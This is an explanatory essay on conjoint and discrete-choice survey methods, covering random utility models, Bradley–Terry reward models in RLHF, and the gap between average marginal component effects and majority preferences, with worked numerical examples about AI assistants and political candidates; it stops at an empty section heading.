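# What Conjoint and Discrete-Choice Methods Can and Cannot Reveal about Human Values for AI

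## What are conjoint and discrete-choice experiments, and how do they resemble preference data for AI?

A conjoint or discrete-choice experiment is a survey in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes. Researchers use the choices to work out how much each attribute matters. Market researchers took up the method in the early 1970s because asking customers about imaginary cars or hotels was far cheaper than building prototypes. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists later uses in health economics (choices between treatments), political science (choices between candidates or between immigrants) and research on how people deal with computers (choices about care robots and workplace monitoring, among other things).

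Researchers now use these experiments to study preferences about AI systems. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 829 people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany chose between pairs of AI systems with different traits. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents compared hiring systems in which the AI decided alone, screened applicants for a human, or only made suggestions.

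AI developers also collect people's choices. They show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and use the replies to train the next version. The statistical methods are nearly the same as those used in preference surveys, though few of the people who do this work think of it as one.

### One choice between two AI assistants

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between two hypothetical subscription plans, six times over. The plans differed in price and in three ways of handling conversations. A task of that kind might look like this (the particular combination is invented):

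| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $20 | $10 |
| Human reviewers read conversations | No | Yes |
| Conversations train the model | Yes | No |
| Answers contain sponsored content | No | Yes |

Each row is an *attribute*, and each entry in a row is one of that attribute's *levels*. Each column describes one complete assistant and is called a *profile*. The table and the question "which would you choose?" together make up a *choice task*. Neither assistant is better on every row, so the respondent has to give something up, and the researcher wants to know what.

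In a *forced choice*, the respondent must name A or B. Zou also let people answer "neither", which is an *opt-out*. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, suggest that forcing a choice may make people think harder about the trade-off, whereas an opt-out reveals who would reject every option. A forced choice records a preference even from someone who finds both assistants unacceptable. Zou left the "neither" answers out of the estimation, so the dollar values describe trade-offs among people who would take some plan.

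Even a short list of attributes produces far more profiles than anyone can test. Bansak and colleagues ran an experiment on presidential candidates with ten attributes, which allowed 233,280 possible candidates. Their 503 respondents completed 15 tasks each and saw about 15,000 profiles, so most profiles never appeared and hardly any pair came up twice. Analysts in the econometric tradition deal with this by assuming a formula that ties choices to attributes and estimating its weights, while those in the causal tradition draw the attribute levels at random and average over everything except the attribute of interest.

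### Utility plus noise

The econometric tradition began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how an observer compares two things, such as specimens of handwriting judged for excellence. He supposed that each specimen sets off some inner process and that one specimen seems better when the two processes differ "at least on this occasion", so the same observer might judge otherwise another day. R. Duncan Luce published another probabilistic model of choice in 1959. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on both in his working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). This work grew into the standard method for studying choices such as whether to travel by car or bus, and he later shared a Nobel prize for it.

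McFadden kept the psychologists' mathematics but interpreted its randomness differently. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists treated each individual's choice as intrinsically random, while McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the randomness reflects what the analyst does not know about people and their options. In his own account in Access Magazine, he starts from differences in taste across the population, so that as a price rises, one person after another reaches a tipping point and switches. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, which is convenient for estimation but a problem when the question is whether people disagree.

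Discrete-choice experiments apply this theory to designed surveys, as Louviere and Woodworth proposed in 1983. In *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010) object to grouping the two methods together. They trace conjoint analysis to a mathematical theory of rankings from the 1960s that had no account of error, and say that many studies advertised as conjoint analysis are really discrete-choice experiments. For surveys in which people choose between profiles, the disagreement is about the theory behind the analysis, since respondents see the same kind of table either way.

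The theory itself is short. In a *random utility model*, the total utility that a person gets from option a is

U_a = u_a + ε_a

where u_a is the systematic part, usually a sum of weights for the levels that a has, and ε_a is random noise. The person chooses a over b when U_a is larger than U_b, which is to say when ε_b is smaller than ε_a + (u_a − u_b). To turn this into a probability, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the noise. McFadden assumed independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided relative of the bell curve, for which the probability that ε falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

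Write d for the utility difference u_a − u_b and hold ε_a fixed for a moment. The probability that b falls short is then exp(−exp(−(ε_a + d))). It remains to average over all the values that ε_a could take. Substituting t = exp(−ε_a) reduces the average to an integral that anyone with a little calculus can do:

P(a over b) = ∫ exp(−t·exp(−d)) · exp(−t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

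Put the utilities back in and the result is the *binary logit*:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b)))

The probability of choosing a is one half when the two utilities are equal, and it approaches 1 as a's utility increases relative to the other option's. It depends only on the difference between the utilities, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. With more than two options, the probability of choosing a is exp(u_a) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the options. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that normally distributed noise would give the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead. For two options, that model's curve is hard to distinguish from the logit by eye.

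If the effects Zou reports hold near an even split, they imply weights of roughly 0.46 for no human review, 0.27 for no sponsored content, 0.12 for no training on conversations and −0.041 for each dollar of monthly price. Of the two assistants above, A then has a utility of 0.46 + 0.27 − 0.82 = −0.09, and B has 0.12 − 0.41 = −0.29. The difference of 0.20 gives A a 55% chance of being chosen under the formula. If B's provider stops human review, B's utility rises to 0.17, which is 0.26 above A's, and A's chance drops by about 11 percentage points, to 44%.

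Dividing one weight by another shows how much of one feature people would trade for another. Here, 0.46 divided by 0.041 is about 11, which means people would pay about $11 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations (Zou's unrounded figure is $11.20).

The same change has a much smaller effect when one option is already strongly preferred. If B were so expensive that it trailed by 3 units of utility, ending human review would raise its chance of being chosen only from 4.7% to 7.3%. The same utility weight can therefore shift choice probabilities by different amounts, so reading a percentage-point effect as a utility weight leads to errors when those probabilities are near 0% or 100%.

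In practice the weights are unknown, so the analyst estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the choices people made most probable.

### The same formula in a reward model

A *reward model* scores an AI system's responses, and developers train it on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response an *annotator* preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one says, in effect, that the student was busy and the professor will have to cope. The developer pools many such comparisons, typically from many annotators, and fits the model so that preferred responses tend to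 score higher than rejected ones. The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model further. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The usual rule for fitting the scores assumes that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability

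P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

where r_a and r_b are the two scores. Machine-learning researchers call this the *Bradley–Terry model*. It is the binary logit with the letter r in place of u, and Zeng and colleagues derive it just as McFadden did, from utility plus Gumbel noise. The fitting procedure carries over too. For each comparison, the standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label the annotator chose, so making the total loss small is the same thing as maximum likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training of a reward model as "logistic regression on reward differences". Its scores share the logit's indifference to a common shift: add any amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt, and every predicted preference stays as it was. A score of 4 on its own means nothing.

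Early work on language models was even closer to choice experiments with more than two options. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that people at first picked the best of four responses, and that researchers later switched to pairs.

In a conjoint experiment, the researcher specifies the attributes and estimates a weight for each, whereas a reward model uses a large neural network to score raw text without a list of attributes. Researchers collecting preference data for AI also don't vary politeness while holding accuracy and length fixed. The polite reply to the professor is also longer and more detailed, and the label alone doesn't show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

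Conjoint studies and AI preference data also serve different ends. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which aims to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which aims to act in it. A biased estimate in a survey article misleads its readers, but the same bias in a reward model directly affects a product's behaviour, because the training algorithm pushes towards whatever scores well. Lambert and colleagues prefer to treat a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values. That seems the safer starting point, because the labels are only judgments made under instructions, often in a hurry, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

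### Averaging instead of modelling

The logit is right only if people choose roughly as it assumes, and they may not. A respondent may look at the price, stop reading and pick the cheaper plan. To avoid this problem, *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) proposed that political scientists treat a conjoint survey as a randomised experiment with many treatments at once. A computer randomly draws the level of every attribute for every profile, and the analyst compares averages without assuming anything about how people decide.

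The quantity that they defined is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE: the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one of its attributes switches from one level to another. In the case of human review, the calculation goes as follows. Take an assistant without human review and a particular competitor, and find the probability that people choose the assistant. Introduce human review, leave everything else about both assistants alone, and find the probability again. The difference is the effect in that one setting. Repeat this for every combination of the assistant's other attributes and the competitor's attributes, and average the differences, giving each combination the weight it has in the *profile distribution*, meaning how often it occurs. In symbols, for a switch from level t₀ to level t₁,

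AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σ p(c) × [P(chosen given t₁ and c) − P(chosen given t₀ and c)]

where c stands for one such combination, p(c) is its weight, and each probability is an average over the people in the population.

In the two settings worked out earlier, ending human review gained B about 11.4 points in the close contest and 2.6 in the lopsided one. If these were the only settings and were equally common, the AMCE would be the average of the two gains, 7 points.

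Random assignment lets the analyst estimate the effect of removing human review, even though nobody can observe the same person making the same choice with and without it. When the computer draws each attribute independently, the analyst can subtract the share of human-review profiles that respondents chose from the share of no-review profiles that they chose. In the candidate experiment of Bansak and colleagues, describing a candidate as straight rather than gay raised the probability of support by about 4 percentage points. The 2026 experiment on AI hiring works the same way, with six attributes and eight tasks for each respondent.

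Hainmueller and colleagues have to assume that earlier tasks do not affect answers to later ones and that it does not matter which profile appears on the left. Both assumptions can be at least partly tested, for example by comparing answers to the first task with answers to the rest. Researchers disagree about what the resulting average means and whether anything about majorities can be inferred from it.

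Nothing stops a researcher from using both methods on the same data. Zou randomised the attributes and then fitted a logit.

### What a percentage leaves open

Suppose two assistants differ only in that human reviewers read the conversations of one of them, and respondents choose the private one 55% of the time. Quite different populations could produce that figure. Everyone might slightly prefer privacy and pick the private assistant 55 times in 100, which is how the psychologists would have read it. Alternatively, 55 people in 100 might always pick it and 45 always pick the other, which is nearer to McFadden's reading. A third possibility is that 10 people in 100 always pick the private assistant, while the other 90 have no preference and choose at random. A logit with one set of weights for everyone gives the same utility difference, 0.20, in all three cases.

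So it helps to distinguish what most people prefer, how much they care, and who disagrees. Most people in the first two populations prefer privacy, while most in the third are indifferent. Only the second includes anyone who opposes it. The people who care most are in the second and third populations, but the pooled percentage doesn't show that they exist.

Repeated choices by the same person can help to tell such populations apart, and the mixed logit and latent class models use them to let weights differ between people. It is harder to measure how much people care. A price attribute can show that somebody would give up $11 a month for privacy, but $11 matters more to a respondent who could buy a day's food with it than to one who would barely notice it.

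## What does the average effect in a conjoint experiment measure?

The AMCE is also a pooled percentage, and readers often mistake it for a report of what most people want. Schwarz and Coppock (2022), in *What Have We Learned about Gender from Candidate Choice Experiments?*, reanalysed 67 experiments from around the world and found that being a woman gains a candidate about 2 percentage points on average. This does not imply that most voters prefer women, that voters who prefer women outnumber the others by 2 points, or that a woman is 2 points more likely to win an election.

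Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that the AMCE can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, replied that it correctly measures a different quantity, how much an attribute changes a candidate's expected vote share. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, a conference discussion of early versions of the two papers, judged that both sides' claims are true. In his view, they agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about whether it is useful for studying elections. The answer affects much research because the AMCE is still among the quantities researchers most often estimate from conjoint data, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) notes.

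### Five voters and four candidates

Abramson and colleagues illustrate their result with a five-voter election, an example that Imai reproduces. The candidates are a male Republican, a female Republican, a male Democrat and a female Democrat. Three voters rank them in that order, so they care most about electing a Republican and slightly prefer men. The other two care most about electing a woman. They rank the female Democrat first, then the female Republican, the male Democrat and the male Republican.

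Three voters in five therefore prefer a man to a woman of the same party. The AMCE depends on how many of the other three candidates each candidate beats. For each Republican voter, the two men beat 3 and 1 rivals and the two women beat 2 and 0, so a man beats one more rival than a woman on average. For each of the other two voters, the men beat 0 and 1 and the women beat 2 and 3, so a man beats two fewer rivals than a woman on average. Across the five voters, these differences sum to 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1. Dividing by five voters and three rivals gives an AMCE of −1/15. Being male lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 6.7 percentage points, although most voters prefer men.

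Men would also win three of the four possible contests between a man and a woman, each by three votes to two. In the fourth, all five voters choose the female Republican over the male Democrat. That landslide makes the average negative, because a vote share includes every vote, even those the winner does not need.

Every voter in this election has clear and consistent preferences. Abramson and colleagues stress that the reversal can happen even when respondents are perfectly rational, and that assuming a formal model of voting does not rule it out.

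### An assistant with three features

Bansak and colleagues use a slightly larger example, which also works for AI assistants. Suppose an assistant may or may not remember earlier conversations (feature A), link to its sources (B) and offer opinions on moral questions (C). That makes eight possible assistants. People come in three types:

| | Share of people | Looks first for | Then for | Then for |
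|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30% | A | B | C |
| Type 2 | 40% | C | B | no A |
| Type 3 | 30% | no C | B | no A |

A person considers the second feature only when two assistants tie on the first, and the third only when they tie on both. Real people may be less strict, but *Lexicographic Preferences in Candidate Choice* argues that voters similarly look mainly at a candidate's party and use gender and race mostly to break ties.

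Suppose all eight assistants are equally likely to appear, both as the assistant being evaluated and as its competitor. A Type 1 person ranks the four assistants with memory above the four without it. Adding memory moves an assistant up four places, so it beats four more of the eight possible competitors and its chance of being chosen rises by 50 percentage points. The feature a person looks at second moves an assistant by two places, or 25 points, and the feature they look at third moves it by one place, or 12.5 points.

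Memory raises the probability by 50 points among the 30% who look for it first and lowers it by 12.5 points among everyone else:

AMCE of A = 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 12.5 = +6.25 points

So the average effect of memory is positive even though 70% of people would rather do without it. For moral opinions, the same sum is 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 12.5 − 0.3 × 50 = +8.75 points, which is similar to the effect of memory, although 70% of people want the opinions. Links to sources, which everybody wants but nobody puts first, have an AMCE of 25 points.

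If people voted between an assistant with memory and one without it, the one with memory would win 10 of the 16 possible pairings, even though most people dislike memory, other things being equal. Type 1 always votes for the assistant with memory. In the eight pairings where the assistants differ on moral opinions, Types 2 and 3 split, so one of them joins Type 1 and the assistant with memory wins with 60% or 70% of the vote. It also wins the two pairings in which the assistants agree on moral opinions and only it links to its sources, and loses the other six.

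| | Average effect | People who prefer it, other things equal | Contests it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being male, in the five-voter election | −6.7 points | 60% | 3 of 4 |
| Memory, in the assistant example | +6.25 points | 30% | 10 of 16 |

The AMCE of memory has the same sign as its record in contests and the opposite sign to what most people prefer. For male candidates, the AMCE differs in sign from both. The sign of an AMCE is therefore not a reliable guide to either contest results or majority preference.

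Averaged over the 16 pairings, the assistant with memory gets 56.25% of the vote. This share also differs from the AMCE, which compares an assistant with memory to the same assistant without it, each against a competitor that may or may not have memory. Bansak and colleagues report that some applied work has confused this kind of vote share with the AMCE.

### Borda scores

Abramson and colleagues proved that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) adds up preferences in the same way as a voting method called the Borda rule when the experimenter draws all attribute levels evenly and independently. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the highest total wins.

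The reasoning is short. Suppose there are Q possible profiles, and write b(x) for the number that a person ranks below profile x. If every profile is equally likely to be the competitor, the person chooses x with probability b(x)/Q. The AMCE is an average difference between such probabilities, so

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = (average b with level t₁ − average b with level t₀) / Q

where the averages run over people and over the profile's other attributes. (The five-voter election leaves out contests between identical candidates, which is why it divides by three and not by four.) Someone who puts a feature first spreads the scores with and without it far apart, and someone who uses it as a tie-breaker hardly separates them. Averaging these gaps mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity.

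Experimenters don't always draw levels evenly. They may make some levels rare, or rule out odd combinations such as a free plan with a personal human adviser. Bansak and colleagues extend the proof to these designs by replacing the number of rivals that a profile beats with an *expected Borda score*:

g(x) = Q × P(the person ranks a randomly drawn competitor below x)

If all profiles are equally likely, g is the ordinary Borda score. Under any profile distribution, the AMCE is the difference between the average g of profiles with one level and the average g of profiles with the other, divided by Q. An uneven distribution can change the AMCE because it changes which competitors a profile is compared with.

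The proof requires the experimenter to draw the two profiles in a pair independently of each other, as most conjoint experiments do. Attributes within a profile can be correlated, so expensive assistants may have more features than cheap ones. But if the experimenter always paired expensive assistants with expensive ones and cheap with cheap, the two groups would face different competitors, and a single score against a common field would no longer describe the results.

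Under the Borda formula, the sign of the AMCE must follow the majority when a feature shifts everyone's choices by the same number of points, m. If the shift is upwards for a share p of people and downwards for the rest, the AMCE is (2p − 1) × m, which is positive exactly when p is more than a half. The sign can go against the majority when supporters and opponents give the feature different places in their rankings.

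### How many people could be on each side?

Abramson and colleagues give conditions under which the AMCE and the majority agree, as well as a method for bounding the share of respondents who prefer a feature. The assistant example shows why the AMCE alone may leave a wide range of possible shares. Suppose each person either always likes memory or always dislikes it, whatever the other features are. Memory must then shift that person's choices by at least 12.5 points and at most 50. With an AMCE of +6.25, the share of supporters is lowest, at 30%, when each supporter shifts by 50 points and each opponent by 12.5. It is highest, at 90%, when each supporter shifts by 12.5 points and each opponent by 50. The three types above fall at the bottom of this range.

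More attributes widen the range. Eight attributes of two levels each give 256 profiles, and a feature that someone considers last moves their choices by only 1/256, or about 0.4 points. An AMCE of 2 points, the size that Schwarz and Coppock found for women, could then occur if anywhere from 5% to 100% of people preferred the feature. Without further assumptions, only an AMCE above roughly 25 points would guarantee that a majority prefers it.

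A larger sample would not reduce this uncertainty. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) asked people to rank several profiles at a time and cut standard errors by as much as 55%. They proved that the method estimates the same AMCE as a forced choice, so it gives a more precise average but doesn't show how many people lie on either side.

### The left-handed candidate

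Bansak and colleagues use an example about left-handed and right-handed candidates to show why a measure that mixes the direction and intensity of preferences can be useful. If voters prefer candidates who share their handedness when everything else is equal, an enormous majority would favor right-handed candidates, since most people are right-handed. That majority might be larger than the majority for any policy. Yet handedness would decide almost no votes, because candidates nearly always differ in something that matters more to voters.

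Suppose 90% of voters are right-handed, and all voters prefer candidates who share their handedness but use it only to break ties. If candidates are described by eight two-level attributes, two random profiles differ only in handedness about 0.4% of the time. The AMCE of being right-handed is then (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.4, or about 0.3 percentage points. A campaign manager would learn much more from this AMCE than from the 90% figure.

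Now suppose that one voter in a hundred is a left-hander who puts handedness before everything else. These voters alone lower a right-handed candidate's expected vote share by 0.5 percentage points, and the AMCE falls to about −0.2. The AMCE correctly indicates that a party seeking votes should very slightly prefer a left-handed candidate, but a newspaper that reported "voters prefer left-handed candidates" would be wrong about nine voters in ten. The AMCE can therefore help predict votes, as Bansak and colleagues argue, and still have the opposite sign from most voters' preference, as Abramson and colleagues argue.

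Bansak and colleagues call the mixture "a feature, not a bug" and compare it with a medical trial. A drug that saves a few lives and gives many patients a mild, temporary side effect can improve average long-term health even though most patients gain nothing. The comparison is fair when the aim is to count votes, since every vote has equal weight. It is weaker when the aim is to weigh people's interests, because a doctor can put all patients on one scale of health, whereas the AMCE reflects only how each person ranks a feature relative to the others on offer. Type 1 people would make the same choices whether they longed for a memory or barely cared about any of the three features.

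### When nobody is holding an election

Bansak and colleagues point out that the AMCE also measures an attribute's average effect on choices outside elections, so it suits a company that sells one of several competing assistants. If the company adds memory, some Type 1 customers will switch to its assistant because of it, while most other customers will choose based on features they care about more. An AMCE of +6.25 points estimates the gain in customers, provided that people make the same choices when buying as they do in surveys and that competing products resemble those in the experiment. The company has no commercial reason to care that 70% of people would rather not have the feature.

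Public votes on AI policy come even closer to the original setting. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 respondents each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. One could read an AMCE from this experiment as the support that a provision would add to a package in a public vote between two packages. But a real referendum usually sets a proposal against the status quo, and if the proposal needs a majority, support beyond that doesn't help it pass. A government that wants to know whether its proposal would pass therefore needs to estimate the probability of winning, which the AMCE doesn't measure.

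The study mainly reports *marginal means*, the share of profiles with a given level that people choose. Marginal means don't need a reference level, but they average over the same contests and mix direction and intensity in the same way. In the assistant example, the marginal mean is 53.1% with memory and 46.9% without it. A marginal mean above 50% doesn't show that most people want the feature.

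The vote-share interpretation does not apply when a developer has to choose one behaviour for everybody. Suppose a government office provides a single assistant to all citizens and must decide whether it remembers conversations. The assistant has no competitors, so there is no vote share to gain. If the office adds memory because the AMCE is positive, it goes against the preference of 70% of the public. Perhaps it should, if the other 30% badly need the feature, but the experiment has shown only that they rank it above links and moral opinions. The office would need to know what people lose with memory and without it, and it might do better to let each citizen switch memory on or off.

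Much research on values for AI is closer to the office's problem than the company's. In a survey about how an AI system should treat people, a higher average choice share for one answer is a poor reason to tell a developer that "the public" wants it.

### Can the same data show what the majority wants?

Because the AMCE is a plain average, analysts can estimate it without knowing how any one contest would have turned out or how any one person would have chosen. To identify a majority, however, they must establish whether the figure for each contest or person lies above or below 50% before counting.

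To find the share of people who prefer memory, the analyst has to classify each person. Bansak and colleagues propose that a person prefers a feature if they would choose profiles with it over profiles without it more than half the time, across all combinations of the other attributes. Respondents typically answer too few questions for the analyst to tell. Suppose each person in the assistant example completes six tasks, three of which compare an assistant with memory to one without. Type 1 people pick memory every time, so the analyst classifies them correctly. Types 2 and 3 reject memory in only 10 of the 16 possible pairings, because other features usually determine their choice. An analyst who went by the majority of each person's three answers would misclassify 32% of Types 2 and 3 and conclude that 52% of the population prefers memory, when the true figure is 30%.

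Recruiting more respondents would not help, since the error arises within each person's answers. Reducing the error to 5% of Types 2 and 3 would take about 40 relevant comparisons per person, or about 80 tasks. With eight attributes instead of three, a tie-breaker would decide so few choices that even 80 tasks would be far too few. Bansak and colleagues therefore consider the share essentially impossible to estimate from conjoint experiments of the usual size, and suggest that researchers who want it ask people directly about the attribute. That seems sensible for questions such as whether an assistant should remember conversations. But the answers won't show what people would give up for this feature, so a survey may need both kinds of question.

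The probability of winning a majority is a little easier to estimate. The analyst adds up the votes within each contest and then counts the contests that a feature wins. Bansak and colleagues count 16,383 possible contests between a female and a male candidate when profiles have eight two-level attributes. A fairly large experiment, with 1,000 respondents and 20 tasks each, yields 20,000 choices, which is hardly more than one per contest and too few to show what a majority prefers. The analyst therefore has to fit a model to the observed contests to predict the rest. This is more promising than classifying individuals because everyone's answers contribute to each prediction, and simulations by Bansak and colleagues gave encouraging first results. They add that experimenters could improve precision by always pairing a profile that has the feature with one that lacks it.

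A newer method is meant to estimate the share as well. In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) return to a logit model but use a neural network to predict each respondent's utility weights from characteristics such as age, party and education. The estimate for each respondent therefore also draws on the answers of people with similar characteristics. Hainmueller was among the scholars who had earlier said that the share could not be recovered.

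The three authors applied the method to an experiment by Saha and Weeks, in which 1,191 people each compared three pairs of political candidates. The average effect of gender was close to zero, yet the model predicted that 83% of respondents preferred women. Gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in utility between candidates, so the preference was widespread but rarely decided a choice. Describing a candidate as empathetic also had an average effect near zero, but in that case the model predicted a nearly even split, with 49% of respondents in favour and 51% against.

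They also revisited a 2020 experiment by Graham and Svolik, known for the finding that only 11.7% of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. According to the model, more than 95% of respondents disliked each of the seven undemocratic acts in the experiment, such as prosecuting journalists, but many cared more about party and policy. Someone who saw only the 11.7% could easily and wrongly conclude that most Americans are indifferent to democracy.

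These shares depend on assumptions that the AMCE doesn't need. The model adds up the utilities of separate attributes, so it misses combinations that people like or dislike as a whole unless the analyst includes them. Acharya and colleagues say that statisticians have yet to work out formal confidence intervals for shares such as the 83%. A more basic problem is that the model gives the same weights to everyone with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose that in every such group 60% of people preferred women and 40% preferred men just as strongly. The model would predict that every respondent mildly prefers women, so the estimated share preferring women would be 100% instead of 60%.

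## How far do the results depend on which options people are shown?

In the example of the three types of people, half of the assistants linked to their sources and half offered moral opinions. Suppose instead that 95% of assistants have each of these features, while half still have memory and nobody's preferences change. The AMCE of memory then falls from +6.25 points to about −13.7.

Type 1 people look at memory first, so adding it still raises an assistant's chances with them by 50 points. Types 2 and 3 consider memory only when two assistants match on both links and opinions. Two assistants match on a feature that 95% of them have with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and they match on both features with probability 0.905², or about 82%. With an even split it was 25%. When the assistants do match, adding memory turns a win into a tie if the competitor has memory, and a tie into a loss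 if it doesn't. That costs half a vote either way, so

AMCE of A = 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.905² = 0.150 − 0.287 = −0.137

| Share of assistants with links, and with opinions | Pairs that match on both | Average effect of memory | Contests that memory wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | +6.25 points | 63% |
| 75% | 39% | +1.3 points | 49% |
| 95% | 82% | −13.7 points | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | −20 points | 0% |

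When the assistants differ a lot, few Type 2 and Type 3 people get as far as comparing memory. As the assistants become more alike, memory decides more of these people's choices, and the 70% who dislike it have more influence on the average. The AMCE changes sign when about 78% of assistants have the other two features. In the last row, only memory varies, and the sign of the AMCE matches the majority's preference.

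An AMCE is therefore specific to a profile distribution as well as to a population. The even split is not neutral here either, because it makes matches as rare as possible and so gives memory the best result that any mix of links and opinions could produce.

### When stakes change the answer

For each of the three types, every feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of utility, and weights of 4, 2 and 1 would reproduce all their choices. The average can also change because one attribute alters how people feel about another, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

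Suppose people are 20 percentage points more likely to choose an AI system that acts without asking permission when it books restaurants, but 30 points less likely when it manages a pension. If h is the share of high-stakes tasks in the experiment, the AMCE of autonomy is 20 − 50h points. An experimenter who shows low-stakes and high-stakes tasks equally often will get −5 and may report that people mildly dislike autonomy. With 10% high-stakes tasks, the same people's preferences would produce +15, and neither average is the effect of autonomy for restaurants or for pensions.

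De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out that if attributes never affected one another in this way, researchers could ask about each one separately instead of running a conjoint experiment. The profile distribution therefore matters most in the studies where conjoint experiments are most useful.

### Pro-choice Republicans

Most researchers seem to have given little thought to how often each option appears. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% made all levels equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their distribution in the main text. Hainmueller and colleagues had suggested equal probabilities as a default, but they also asked researchers to justify whatever they chose.

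The alternative is a *population AMCE*, which weights profiles by how often they occur in a target setting. (The population in the name is one of profiles, not of people.) It differs from the AMCE under equal probabilities by

Σ effect(c) × [target share of c − experimental share of c]

where c again stands for one combination of the other attributes and the competitor's attributes. The difference is large when the effect varies across combinations and the experiment shows some of them much too often.

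De la Cuesta and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 Americans each compared ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. Because the computer drew party and abortion policy independently, two-thirds of the Republican candidates were pro-choice or neutral on abortion. De la Cuesta and colleagues checked 296 actual Republican legislators and found that one was pro-choice and two were neutral.

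When all values of each attribute were equally likely to appear, being a woman changed support for congressional candidates by only −0.09 percentage points, which suggested that voters paid no attention to gender in these elections. When De la Cuesta and colleagues instead gave the candidates the characteristics of real members of the 115th Congress, the effect was −2.0 points with the characteristics of Republican members and +5.7 with those of Democrats. For presidential candidates, the effect stayed close to the original −2.4 points under either party's distribution, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

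The confidence intervals around the two congressional figures exclude zero, but they come from simulations. Ono and Burden had already run their survey with equal probabilities, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the answers and used it to simulate surveys with realistic candidates. The intervals show how precise such a survey would be if the model were right. When de la Cuesta and colleagues instead reweighted the actual answers for all offices together, they estimated −2.9 points for Republicans and +2.8 for Democrats, and both intervals included zero. These results are decent evidence that the profile distribution can change the conclusion, but weaker evidence about how voters treat women.

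Party accounted for less than a fifth of the shift among Democratic candidates for Congress, and realistic positions on defence added about 1.6 points. The rest came from many small contributions, so correcting one obviously wrong attribute would not have been enough.

### Showing realistic profiles, or reweighting unrealistic ones

De la Cuesta and colleagues prefer to fix the problem before the survey begins. If researchers know how often each complete profile occurs, they can draw profiles at those rates. Often they know only how common each level is, for example that 30% of products have some feature. They can then draw each attribute separately, using the real rates of its levels. This gives the right average as long as no interaction involves three or more attributes. A researcher interested in a single attribute can also draw its levels with equal probability and draw the other attributes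 at their real rates, which usually gives a more precise estimate.

For completed surveys, they propose fitting a linear model with all pairwise interactions between attributes, then weighting those interactions by the target shares. The model also allows an attribute's effect to depend on the competing option's level of the same attribute.

This second remedy would fail in the assistant example. When all eight assistants are equally common, adding memory lowers an assistant's chance of being chosen by 12.5 points among Types 2 and 3, whatever its other features are. The model would therefore detect no interactions and would estimate +6.25 for every target distribution, including the one in which the true effect is −13.7. The effect of memory depends on whether two assistants match on links and opinions, and the model has no term for that. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend a test for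 interactions among three attributes of a profile, but that test would also detect nothing. The error would be smaller if people applied their priorities less strictly.

An analyst could avoid the model by weighting each observed choice. A feature that 95% of real assistants have, but only half of those in the survey, would get a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 when it is present and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 when it is absent. A choice involves two such features in each of two assistants, so its weight is the product of four of these numbers. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the resulting loss of information by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of an observation. Here it is about a tenth of the actual sample, which makes standard errors more than three times as large. With a dozen such features, practically none of the information would be left. Researchers would need far fewer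 responses for the same precision if the survey showed each feature as often as it occurs in real assistants.

### Ganter's objection

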